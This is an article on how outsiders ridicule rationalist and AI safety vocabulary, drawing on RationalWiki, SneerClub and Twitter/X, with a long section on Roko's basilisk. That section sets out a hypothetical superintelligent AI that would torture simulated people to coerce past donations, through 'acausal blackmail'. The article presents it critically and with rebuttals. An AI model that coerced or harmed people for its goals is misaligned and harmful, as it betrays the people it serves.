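# Outsider mockery and parody of rationalist and AI safety language

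## Who mocks the way rationalists and AI safety researchers talk?

Since about 2010, outsiders have mocked the way rationalists write and talk, along with the AI safety researchers who picked up their habits. Rationalists are a loose network of people who gathered around the forum LessWrong and related blogs to improve their own reasoning. Many of them also worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI safety is the research and advocacy meant to keep AI from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. The jokes appear on a sceptics' wiki, on a Reddit forum dedicated to them, on Twitter (now X), and in novels, critical books and reviews. They mostly target wording, such as statistical terms in everyday conversation, percentage estimates of the chance that the world will end, and notes at the top of blog posts about how sure the author is.

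### The community and its words

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson began writing with others on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about bringing one's beliefs closer to reality. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, in 2009 and seeded it with a long run of daily essays called the Sequences. They cover probability, cognitive biases, quantum physics and ethics, and many of the community's stock terms come from them. The community used a lot of jargon from the start. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the LessWrong Wiki to 12 March 2009, and by 23 April its editors were discussing how to lay out a page of jargon.

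Rationalist vocabulary spread easily to AI safety because many of the same people built both communities. *AI safety acculturation is neglected*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists), describes rationalists as closer to founders of the field than to newcomers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in late 2025, reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan novel, with their decision to join. Some researchers post findings on LessWrong before anywhere else. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, a professional job in the field is not enough, and applicants must first win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. This gives ambitious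 newcomers a practical reason to learn the dialect.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, list web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions among the main ways the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas. Members then take these ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising that study, lists shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the community's influence. It also notes the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

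Ten phrases give the flavour. Seven of them are in the community's own glossary, *LessWrong jargon*; the exceptions are "epistemic status", "infohazard" and "p(doom)".

| Phrase | In plain words | What its users do with it |
|---|---|---|
| update | become more or less sure of something because of new evidence | report a small shift of opinion without switching sides |
| prior | what you believed before the new evidence came in | show where their reasoning started, so that others can see why they ended up elsewhere |
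| epistemic status | how sure I am of this post, and why | tell readers how far to trust the post before they begin |
| steelman | the strongest form of an opponent's argument, even one the opponent never made | avoid an easy win over a weak version |
| inferential distance | how many steps lie between what you know and what I am trying to tell you | explain why a listener is lost without calling anyone stupid |
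| ugh field | a subject you avoid because thinking about it has become unpleasant | own up to the unopened letter from the tax office |
| shut up and multiply | do the sum, and trust it over your gut when the numbers are large | keep sympathy for one person from outweighing the welfare of thousands |
| infohazard | information that could do harm if it spread | ask others not to repeat something |
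| FOOM | an AI makes itself vastly more intelligent, very fast | name one scenario in the argument over how much warning people would get |
| p(doom) | how likely you think it is that AI kills everyone, or does something about as bad | compare levels of worry in a single number |

"Update" has an exact meaning underneath the casual one. It comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that in its handiest form reads:

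odds after the evidence = odds before it × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a restaurant has closed for good. You ring at lunchtime and nobody answers, which you judge three times as likely if the place has closed as if it hasn't. The odds become 3 to 9, so you have updated from 10 to 25 per cent, and you still think the restaurant is probably open. It is hard to describe this change in ordinary English, because "I changed my mind" is too strong and "I'm starting to wonder" is too vague.

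In conversation, though, people can say "update" without doing a calculation. The glossary records a similar drift in how the community talks about Bayesian reasoning, from a theory of probability to probabilistic reasoning in general, and then to "Good, well done reasoning in general." Mockers have noticed that once a technical word has come to mean "good", a person who uses it can sound as if they are claiming a calculation they never did.

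A writer can state an epistemic status without any arithmetic. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the phrase as how much the reader should trust the author. In one of its examples, a writer admits to writing off the cuff about issues they had left alone for a while and asks for pushback. In another, the writer is more confident than usual because several people had read the argument and agreed with it. Academic papers seldom give such useful information so bluntly.

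Some of the "rationalist jargon" that critics mock comes from statistics or Oxford philosophy. Statisticians were using "prior" long before LessWrong existed, and "infohazard" shortens a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The full term appears in research papers such as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which uses "information hazards" for information too dangerous to share widely and credits Bostrom.

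### Parody, satire, ridicule, sneering

On SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists, someone once proposed a clearer description of the forum to attract more members. A regular replied with an estimate of eight lives saved per post. The joke parodies the way effective altruists rate charities, and readers unfamiliar with those ratings will miss it.

Satire uses humour to criticise conduct or belief, and can do so without imitating how anyone talks. Transformer satirises the reasoning of AI companies by describing them as "the Good Guys(™)", who must build a potentially dangerous technology as fast as they can, before the Bad Guys do. Nobody at those companies puts it like that.

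Ridicule, the broadest of these terms, means presenting a person or a claim as laughable, with or without imitation. In *Rat Traps* (2024), an essay on the decline of rationalist blogging, Sheon Han jokes about reaching for an EpiPen, the injector for severe allergic reactions, when yet another post declares its "epistemic status". Han exempts Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, because his earlier blog used the label while it was still fresh.

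A sneer is ridicule that offers no argument. Both sides use the word, and SneerClub is named after it. When a visitor there said they didn't know enough to follow the discussions, a regular replied that this probably meant the visitor was healthy and well adjusted. The joke contains nothing that a rationalist could check, concede or rebut.

The categories overlap. Parody is close to argument, because anyone who exaggerates a feature of someone's prose also claims that the feature is there, and that claim can be true or false. Parody can also be affectionate or accidental. Han thinks much rationalist writing now parodies itself unintentionally, because admirers copy the early bloggers' tics and little else.

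### Who counts as an outsider

Outsiders are people who do not write as members of the community. They include people who mock LessWrong without having read it, former members, and regular readers who never joined. The last two groups matter a great deal because they know the language well enough to imitate it.

Han is the clearest example of a reader who never joined the community. He found the rationalist blogs in 2015, read the Sequences, and followed several blogs for years, but never went to a meetup or took part on LessWrong. He remembers the writing as often insightful, often annoying, and "unexpectedly vulnerable", but he grew tired of its clichés. Though his essay is full of mockery, he ends it by wondering whether the community can get out of its rut, which suggests he isn't hostile to it.

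In April 2011 David Gerard complained on the discussion page of *LessWrong jargon* that the main page contained no explanations, offered to turn it into a list of short definitions for newcomers, and did so within the week. He later became one of the community's most persistent critics, on both RationalWiki and SneerClub. Some SneerClub regulars likewise began as admirers of Alexander's blog. Such people know which phrases a real rationalist would use, but they may still be unfair, because they may carry old quarrels or remember a community that has since changed.

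Members joke about themselves too, and their jokes are not outsider mockery even when the wording is the same. The glossary defines a "hedon" as a unit that philosophers use to quantify pleasure, and adds, "Note: no actual quantifying is done." Members, who had clearly heard themselves called a cult, also coined "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. In August 2012 an editor asked how to define it without linking the page to "cult" on Google. Even "p(doom)" seems to have entered LessWrong through a doubter, the programmer Tim Tyler, in a May 2009 comment asking why people had so consistently overestimated it.

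For orientation, these are the main places where outsiders have mocked the language between 2010 and late 2026:

- 2010: Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, with a rationalist-style AI enthusiast as a comic figure
- From about 2010: RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki with entries on LessWrong and its ideas
- From the mid-2010s: SneerClub on Reddit, with a second home at the site awful.systems from 2023
- From about 2023: Twitter/X, as "doomer" and "p(doom)" reached a wider public
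- 2024: Han's *Rat Traps*, in the magazine *Asterisk*
- 2025: Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever*, and hostile reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares

### Three checks for a joke

A joke can be funny and wrong, or cruel and right. Laughter doesn't tell these apart, so each kind of joke needs the same three questions:

1. Is it accurate? Does the joke report fairly what somebody said and meant?
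2. Does the fault vanish in plain words? If it does, the trouble was the wording. If the plain version is just as ridiculous, the dispute is about content.
3. Do friendly readers stumble at the same place? Readers with no wish to mock may misunderstand the passage too, or lose patience with it.

Han jokes about selling a bingo card of worn-out rationalist terms: "updating", "inferential distance", "nutpicking" (judging a group by its silliest members), "ugh field", "over-indexed", "orthogonal", "legibility" and "Bayesian". The card is fairly accurate. Four of the eight terms are in *LessWrong jargon*, and that list is old and short, so a missing term proves little. Han notes that "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott and that much of this vocabulary has spread to Silicon Valley at large. Many people who have never visited LessWrong would therefore use terms on the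 card too.

On the second question, the bingo card stops being funny once its terms are put plainly, as "changing your mind" and "subject I avoid". Han says he objects to members who parrot the terms and has little objection to the concepts. The third question is easy to answer here, since Han was a friendly reader for years and got tired of exactly these words. The joke is fair criticism of the wording, but it gives no reason to think the ideas are bad.

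The people being mocked ought to accept the test of plain words, because LessWrong has long recommended a similar exercise. In "rationalist taboo", the parties to an argument give up a disputed word and all its synonyms, and have to say what they mean without them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* has a heading that reads "Type 2d: ESAI discourse impairment", where "ESAI" stands for existential safety for artificial intelligence. Put plainly, this is the danger that people will fail to deal with a threat from AI because they cannot talk about it properly. The heading is comic, especially given its subject, but the worry is still sensible when stated in plain words.

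In July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko suggested in a post that a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, might torture simulated copies of people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. That summary has no jargon to remove, so anyone who finds it absurd is rejecting the idea rather than the wording.

Specialists lose a useful shorthand if they have to explain a term every time they use it, and "I changed my mind" leaves out part of what "I updated a little" means. This check applies to what researchers publish for strangers, not to how they should talk to each other over lunch.

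The best evidence on the third question comes from people who want AI safety to succeed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, includes several of them. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety work, so the outlet is not hostile to the field. In the article, John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, asks for ordinary people who would talk about the risks in their own communities, "not strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language." Akshyae Singh, who trains online video makers to cover AI risk, says his parents can understand the danger when someone explains it. He blames experts who treat explaining as a nuisance. Both men have outreach programmes to promote, which is a reason to discount their views a little, and much of the article is about politics and demography more than vocabulary.

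Newcomers to these communities report the same trouble. *EA glossary* was written because unexplained terms intimidate new effective altruists, who are afraid to ask for a definition in case they look incompetent. On the discussion page of LessWrong's glossary, a self-described newbie argued for adding philosophical words such as "deontology", since readers who had to look them up were being shut out of the conversation for no reason. Both accounts concern people who wanted to join in but were stuck on individual words, so they support jokes about terminology far better than jokes about tone or length.

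A reader's trouble with a text doesn't settle who is at fault, either. Academics have a dialect too, and when someone posted the abstract and introduction of the paper by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, a reader there found them hard to follow and had trouble finding the main point. A joke passes the third check only if a friendly reader gets stuck on the same thing the joke picked out.

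## What did RationalWiki find ridiculous in LessWrong's vocabulary?

RationalWiki is a volunteer-written online encyclopedia that mainly aims to refute pseudoscience and document crank ideas. Peter Lipson, a doctor, and several other contributors started it in May 2007 after administrators of Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia, shut down an argument over his attempt to correct its breast cancer article. RationalWiki's editors write as sceptics and progressives, and they often satirise the beliefs they oppose. They have written about LessWrong since at least 2010. For several years, their account of Roko's basilisk, the scenario in which a future AI tortures people who failed to help build it, was the main public source on the affair.

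### Praise for some coinages, scorn for others

In March 2021, RationalWiki's entry *LessWrong* sorted the forum's content under three headings: "The good", "The meh" and "The bad". Under "The good", the editors listed the coinages "ugh field" and "rationalist taboo" among LessWrong's particularly useful ideas and called the effort behind them commendable. They also liked Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem and noted that people on LessWrong sometimes changed their minds when they met a good argument.

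RationalWiki defines an ugh field slightly wrongly, as "the instinctive distaste our minds have for difficult decisions". People can also have an ugh field about an unopened letter from the tax office, which may not require any decision. Since even sceptics who admire the phrase got it slightly wrong, its meaning is probably less obvious than its users suppose.

Some of the praise is mixed with mockery. Under "Crocker's Rules", a person promises not to take offence so that others can speak frankly. The editors say people mostly invoke the rules so that they can give offence, and get furious when somebody is frank with them. Under "The meh", they complain that most of the jargon comes from the Sequences, which are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, and suggest reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* instead. The section "The bad" opens with "The good bits are not original and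 the original bits are not good." In a separate entry, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the caption to his photograph says it shows his "meat suit" before he uploaded his consciousness into a quantum computer.

RationalWiki's main charge against the vocabulary is that LessWrong's users despise mainstream philosophy, so they keep reinventing existing ideas and giving them new names. The editors call the result a "Seinfeldesque series of superfluous neologisms". As examples, they say LessWrong calls compatibilism "requiredism" and the continuum fallacy "the fallacy of gray".

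### Is requiredism just compatibilism?

Compatibilists believe that people can have free will even if the laws of physics fix everything that happens, and incompatibilists believe that they can't. Yudkowsky defines both terms in his 2008 essay *Thou Art Physics* before adding that his own position "might perhaps be called 'Requiredism.'" He thinks that choice, control and moral responsibility, sensibly understood, *require* determinism, or at least patches of it.

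If you see a red light and decide to brake, you are in control of the car if your decision reliably moves your foot. If a random event in your nerves determines whether your foot moves, you have less control, and it would be odd to call this extra freedom. A compatibilist only has to say that determinism doesn't rule out free will, but Yudkowsky adds that free will would be threatened without determinism. Even an opponent of compatibilism could accept the weaker version of his claim, since anyone who believes in free choice needs choices to lead dependably to actions.

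RationalWiki therefore misreports the essay. Yudkowsky knew the standard term, used it correctly and tentatively proposed a second word for a stronger claim. The stronger claim wasn't new. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can only hold people responsible for actions that flow from their character. In the discussion of *A case for conscious significance*, a post about free will on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter mentions a common retort that most philosophers who call themselves compatibilists are really requiredists, so "compatibilism" is the misleading name. The post's author had been looking for a label for a similar view and was grateful to learn of this one.

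### Is the fallacy of gray just the continuum fallacy?

RationalWiki's second example is stronger. Its page *Continuum fallacy* defines the fallacy as assuming that two positions can't be different because there is a continuum of states between them. In the textbook case, someone argues that there is no real difference between a bald man and a hairy one because nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald.

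Yudkowsky took his version of the fallacy of gray from Marc Stiegler's novel *David's Sling*, in which a character argues that because no one is purely good or purely bad, no one is better than anyone else. The character accepts that pure good and pure evil would be different, but mistakenly treats everybody in between as the same shade. Yudkowsky was thinking chiefly of probability, and of a man who heard that the odds against something were 2 to the power of 750 million to one and concluded that there was still a chance. LessWrong's *Fallacy of Gray* page defines the fallacy roughly as the belief that because nothing is certain, everything is equally uncertain.

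In both the continuum fallacy and the fallacy of grey, someone concludes that there is no difference because there is no sharp division. The example of the bald man raises a question about where one category stops and another starts, but the example of the hopeless odds doesn't, because nobody needs a dividing line to see that one chance in two is better than one in a million. The distinction is real but small, and Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know whether the mistake had an official name. Although RationalWiki's editors called his neologism superfluous, the wiki's page on the continuum fallacy now lists "fallacy of grey" as an alternative name.

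The editors praise "affective death spiral", an example of a coinage that acknowledges what it borrows. *LessWrong jargon* defines it using the halo effect, the psychologists' term for letting one good quality of a person or thing influence your view of the rest. LessWrong adds a feedback loop in which admiration makes you see more virtues, which increases the admiration. Anyone who reads the definition also learns the older term and can look it up.

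By the three checks, the renaming charge is about half accurate, since "requiredism" is a poor example and "the fallacy of gray" is a fair one. The rest of the criticism fails when the ideas are put in plain words, because "control needs reliable causes" and "some greys are darker than others" are sensible remarks, if not very original. A commenter on LessWrong itself called it one of the site's biggest problems that people there invent jargon for ideas that philosophers named long ago, because a reader who wants to learn more won't know what to search for. RationalWiki's editors also cite a LessWrong post, "Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia", to support the general charge. Not pointing readers to earlier work is a real failure of communication, and adding a sentence with the older name would usually fix it.

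### The basilisk affair

Roko was a prolific and respected LessWrong contributor in 2010. On 22 July he published a post about how altruists could give everything to the most important cause without wronging their families. RationalWiki's editors, in *Roko's basilisk*, call it almost incomprehensible to the casual reader. The next day he followed it with "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which contained the argument that made him famous. In plain words it goes like this:

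1. A benevolent superintelligent AI would want people to build it as soon as possible, since about 150,000 people die every day that it might have saved.
2. It would therefore want people in its past to have given all they could to the project.
3. It can't reach into the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish anyone who held back, they may pay up before it exists.
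4. To carry out the threat, it could simulate those who held back and make the simulations suffer. Yudkowsky had argued that a faithful copy of you is you, so you should dread this as you would dread your own pain.
5. The threat can only move people who have thought of it, so merely reading the argument puts you at risk.

The third step depends on a real puzzle in decision theory. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* page explains it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under standard decision theory, each player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

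If your opponent is an exact copy of you and will do whatever you do, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating looks wiser, even though neither copy can influence the other. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" under which such players cooperate. In "acausal trade", two parties strike this kind of bargain without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do. Roko described acausal blackmail, in which one party makes a threat instead of offering a favour.

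Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI based on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. He also suggested that donors who felt the threat already applied to them could escape it by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate the winnings, since on one interpretation of quantum mechanics some version of them is bound to win. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure".

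Yudkowsky replied angrily, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't cause nightmares or supply that motive. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was already having nightmares about the idea. The post and all its comments were gone within four hours. Roko left and deleted everything else he had written there. He came back briefly some months later and wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

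The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators deleted later mentions, leaving pages full of "comment deleted". One user threatened that each time they removed a post, he or she would email right-wing bloggers, hoping to prompt harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky didn't give in.

About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and tried to rename the basilisk "the Babyfucker". The charge of needless renaming is fair here, because the basilisk already had a widely used name. In 2014 it appeared in the webcomic xkcd and in an article in the magazine Slate. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own explanation.

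### How the words made it funny

The name "Roko's basilisk" came from LessWrong's own users. A commenter on the original post compared the idea to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which an image called a basilisk destroys the minds of people who see it. For some months people referred to "the Forbidden Post", until another user came up with "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The name implies that the argument is dangerous, which was the point in dispute. It also makes a moderator's ban on discussing the argument sound like fear of a monster, when the ban might otherwise seem only overcautious.

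"Acausal trade" sounds like a contradiction to a newcomer, because ordinary trade depends on one party's offer causing another to respond. The word "Friendly" adds to the confusion. RationalWiki's editors explain that Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a system that preserves human values, whether or not it is nice to you. The torturer in Roko's story is supposed to be a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that resorted to torture and blackmail wouldn't deserve the name, but by then the term was already easy to mock.

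According to the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the scenario rests on at least four premises that are almost unique to LessWrong. The post describes the basilisk as basically a meme for mocking the forum, or tech geeks in general. Anyone retelling the story properly has to explain these premises first, and an unsympathetic listener can laugh at each one.

But the vocabulary is only partly why the argument sounds ridiculous. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, retold it with almost no jargon, and his version is sillier than the original. In it, an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Tom and Egbert never meet, but Egbert happens to simulate someone like Tom, and Tom happens to daydream about something like Egbert. Tom takes the daydream seriously enough to buy the books.

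### "God" and "prayer"

In its best-known joke about LessWrong's vocabulary, RationalWiki tells readers that much of the page will make more sense if they mentally replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

RationalWiki's editors report that Yudkowsky doesn't consider open discussion of acausal trade with possible superintelligences to be provably safe. With religious words swapped in, he doubts that discussing prayer to possible gods is safe. In the same terms, the rest of the story is about an all-powerful being who sends people to hell for giving too little and spares those who never heard the message. The editors also recall that the Singularity Institute used to claim eight lives saved per dollar donated, which is probably the source of the SneerClub regular's estimate of eight lives saved per post.

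The swap shows that Roko's argument has a similar structure to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that believing in God is worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward or punishment is infinite. Roko's donors face a similar calculation, in which a vast penalty outweighs its small probability. The classic objection to Pascal is that another god might punish people for believing out of self-interest, and it applies to Roko's argument too, since another AI might punish people for obeying the first one. Yudkowsky had pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, but his reply disappeared with the rest of the thread. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager and said that it failed for the same reason.

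In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments. She sees the expectation of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form outside any church.

The joke also obscures a good deal, including Roko's conclusion that people should not build this AI. Similar advice would make little sense in Pascal's argument, because God's existence doesn't depend on what people decide, whereas an AI will exist only if people build it.

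"Prayer" fits even less well. People who pray address someone they hope is listening, and usually ask for something. The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma send no message, and they rely on knowing that they will choose alike rather than on faith. A reader who substitutes "prayer" for the original term won't learn from it that the puzzle exists, or that philosophers outside LessWrong argue about it.

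The swap also doesn't show exactly where the argument breaks. RationalWiki's editors do better in the serious part of their page, where they list about a dozen conditions that must all hold for the basilisk to work. If each of twelve conditions had an independent, even chance of being true, the chance of all of them holding would be about 1 in 4,000. This may not comfort someone persuaded by Pascal's logic, for whom a 1 in 4,000 chance of prolonged torture is still far too high. Roko once put the chance of harm at something like 1 in 500.

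A stronger objection is that the AI, once it exists, would waste resources by torturing anyone for past stinginess. It would do better to let people believe the threat and then not carry it out. People who refuse to give in to threats also give it no reason to make them. The editors include this objection too, and credit Yudkowsky with making it in his first angry comment.

On the first check, the joke is accurate about the wager's structure but wrong about acausal trade. The basilisk still sounds ridiculous in plain words, as Porter's puppies show, though the prisoner's dilemma doesn't. The evidence on friendly readers is mixed. Roko came to accept the comparison with Pascal, but newcomers seem to have been confused about something more basic. One of them asked beneath a careful explanation on LessWrong, "So do I have to worry or not? I'm very confused," and somebody answered, "No."

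### Who believed it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about the banned idea to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong, including the sentence "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. By 2021 RationalWiki's claim was much weaker. Its editors wrote that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true, though they advocated almost all of its premises, and that some people on the forum took it quite seriously.

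The best-known reply from LessWrong's side is *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), by Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Bensinger wrote that other users promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that the ban then stopped them from saying so. He said outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of deleted threads, and assumed that a forum would only ban an idea its members believed. He called the ban a bad strategy. Yudkowsky had already said on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's version would work, but had feared that some variant might, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

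The record mostly supports Bensinger on belief. A 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider circle asked whether people had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, and 189 said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents were self-selected, and the survey came six years after the original post. It also asked about anxiety rather than belief, and many people fear flying even though they know it is safe. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a community terrified of a future torturer.

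RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their page because LessWrong readers were emailing them for help, distressed by an idea that LessWrong refused to discuss. They added a section of advice, which suggests that a therapist would know how to deal with an anxiety the sufferer knows is unreasonable. LessWrong's ban on discussing the idea had also hidden the refutations, so the forum's critics ended up comforting its members.

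It is harder to tell what Yudkowsky himself believed. His 2010 comment is better evidence of what he thought at the time than his 2014 explanation. In the comment, he said that the post potentially gave superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things", but he also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmail knew enough for it to work. One commenter told Bensinger that mockers should just accuse LessWrong of finding the basilisk plausible, rather than of believing in it. In the exchange that followed, Bensinger said he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky had given even a 5 per cent chance to a realistic quick fix that would make the argument work. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky gave perhaps 10 per cent to some viable version. They were estimating slightly different things, but neither thought Yudkowsky had expected the argument to work.

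Both sides agree that the ban spread the idea it was meant to suppress. Searches for "Roko's basilisk" only took off in late 2012, more than two years after LessWrong banned discussion of it. But Yudkowsky's words in capital letters gave mockers something to quote, while a quiet deletion might have passed unnoticed.

Bensinger also complained that critics had the argument backwards. In 2015 RationalWiki introduced the argument as an attempt to make people accept certain ideas about future AI, or even donate money to them. Yet in the original thread David Gerard, the future RationalWiki critic, had written that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, not more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. RationalWiki's 2021 page mentions that Roko wanted to expose a flaw in Yudkowsky's design, but its introduction still presents the basilisk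 as a reason to support the cause.

Critics deserve some of the blame for that misreading, since Roko's reply to Gerard was clear enough, but Roko deserves much of it. He filled his argument with the terms "singleton", "precommitted" and "x-risk", and even readers who followed the affair closely for years mistook his objection to building the AI for an appeal to fund it. He might have prevented the mistake by writing "We should not build this kind of AI" near the top of the post.

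## How do SneerClub and Twitter/X make jokes out of quotations?

SneerClub regulars tend to paste in a passage by a rationalist, add a few words and trust other regulars to see what is funny. People on Twitter/X do the same with shorter passages and a far larger audience. RationalWiki's editors, by contrast, usually explain an idea before they mock it.

### From r/badphilosophy to awful.systems

SneerClub began as an offshoot of r/badphilosophy, a Reddit forum for laughing at bad philosophy online. According to one regular, people kept posting about Yudkowsky and LessWrong there and on sister forums about other academic subjects, and the material didn't always fit, so somebody gave it a forum of its own. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* page dates this to 2016, but it also reproduces r/badphilosophy's advertisement for SneerClub, "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015".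 2015 is the better date because the founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy.

SneerClub's founders took the name from a comment by Yudkowsky about people who disliked his Harry Potter novel. He described a "Sneer Club" as a group that enjoys getting together to pick on designated targets, and he guessed that RationalWiki had started as one. The founders put his comment in their sidebar.

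The comment makes a good exhibit because Yudkowsky phrases a sweeping insult so cautiously. He inserts "I generalize", "I expect" and "I suspect" in brackets, as a careful forecaster might, before concluding that such clubs attract "psychologically f'd-up people". He offers no evidence about anyone's psychology. Readers can see the mismatch for themselves, and SneerClub's founders added no explanation.

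SneerClub's regulars have also posted since 2023 on awful.systems, a site that works much like Reddit, where they keep an archive of old Reddit threads. The reason given in a 2024 announcement of "the return" to Reddit was that Google's AI had been pulling Reddit jokes into its search answers, so members might as well "flood the zone with sludge". By spring 2026 the awful.systems forum listed about 1,250 readers, up from just under 1,000 in autumn 2024. Members were starting one or two threads a week and saving smaller jokes for a weekly thread. Many of the longer posts were about property, tax filings and scandal, and had little to do with anyone's writing.

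The sidebar now reads "Hurling ordure at the TREACLES". "TREACLES" is an anagram of TESCREAL, critics' acronym for a group of ideologies including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. The sidebar also has a warning for visitors: "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate."

### A long passage and a short comment

In one archived thread, a regular pasted part of a conversation between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci about copying a mind into a computer, and added only the comment "Olympic level gymnastics". Pigliucci thought that a person who did this would in some sense be killing their earlier self. Yudkowsky disagreed. He imagined having his brain copied under a general anaesthetic that stopped his neurons firing, and the old body never being woken, so that he would continue in only one place. If both bodies went on thinking, he said,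 killing either would be murder.

The quotation is fair, since the regular gave both men several turns and linked to the full transcript. But the comment doesn't say which step is the contortion, and the view it mocks draws on a serious position in philosophy. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that a person's memories and character continue, whatever the cause. The joke will amuse readers who already find that idea absurd, but others will learn from it only that some people find it absurd.

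A thread from April 2026 works in a similar way. The poster picked out a passage from a 2018 essay in which Scott Alexander argued that something very like God must exist. The passage describes how an AI could "capture" a person. If every exact copy of you is you, an AI that runs a million copies has moved 99.9999 per cent of you into its simulation, since only one of the million and one is outside. The poster called this "a kind of nuts I hadn't happened upon before". The joke is about the idea, which is just as strange in plain words.

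Alexander had published the essay on 1 April. The poster mentioned the date, but only to say that Alexander wanted plausible deniability. Readers who might have taken the essay as a game because of the date now take the date as evidence of bad faith. Alexander may have been half serious, but we can't tell from the quoted passage.

Regulars use nicknames instead of introducing people. Yudkowsky is "Big Yud", and Alexander is sometimes "Scoot". A stranger learns only that the speaker is a regular. Another nickname, "Friend Computer", mocks an idea. A post about the finances of Yudkowsky's institute said it had failed to publish much research on how to build "Friend Computer" and had moved on to arguing that Friend Computer might not be our friend. In the role-playing game *Paranoia*, Friend Computer is the murderous machine that rules an underground city where citizens must be happy or face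 execution. The nickname makes fun of "Friendly AI" for sounding like a slogan that such a machine would use.

Members also imitate the way rationalists talk. One Marxist on SneerClub described being mobbed online and told he was a "blue tribe object level conflict theorist". The parody piles up real terms that Alexander's readers would know until the accusation sounds like a technical label. The "blue tribe" is Alexander's name for educated, liberal Americans, the "object level" is the particular issue as opposed to the general principles behind it, and a "conflict theorist" thinks politics is a fight between interests rather than a search for the best policy.

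Other imitations are lazier. When a member mentioned a girlfriend who was a rationalist, someone expressed surprise that rationalists still had "meatspace relationships with the humanoids". Rationalists don't call people humanoids. The phrase makes them sound like robots from old science fiction, and the joke would work just as well on any group with a reputation for awkwardness.

One thread borrowed its joke from the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, in which a doomsday cult call themselves the Reasonabilists. The heroine explains that if people criticise them, "it'll seem like they are attacking something reasonable." The joke makes a good point about language, since anybody who argues with "rationalists" on a site called LessWrong seems at first to oppose reason. A member then asserted that rationalism was based directly on Scientology, offering no evidence beyond a comparison between Hollywood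 and Silicon Valley.

### Regulars who explain themselves

SneerClub's regulars sometimes make serious arguments. One of them, who thought the rationalists had good goals and liked their habit of thinking in degrees of confidence, complained that a typical post on Alexander's blog says X is obviously true and then builds a thousand careful, well-sourced words on it. Often, he wrote, X isn't obviously true, or is true only if the reader ignores something important. This objection is useful because readers can check the first premise of a post for themselves, and a defender could test the objection by doing so for twenty of Alexander's posts.

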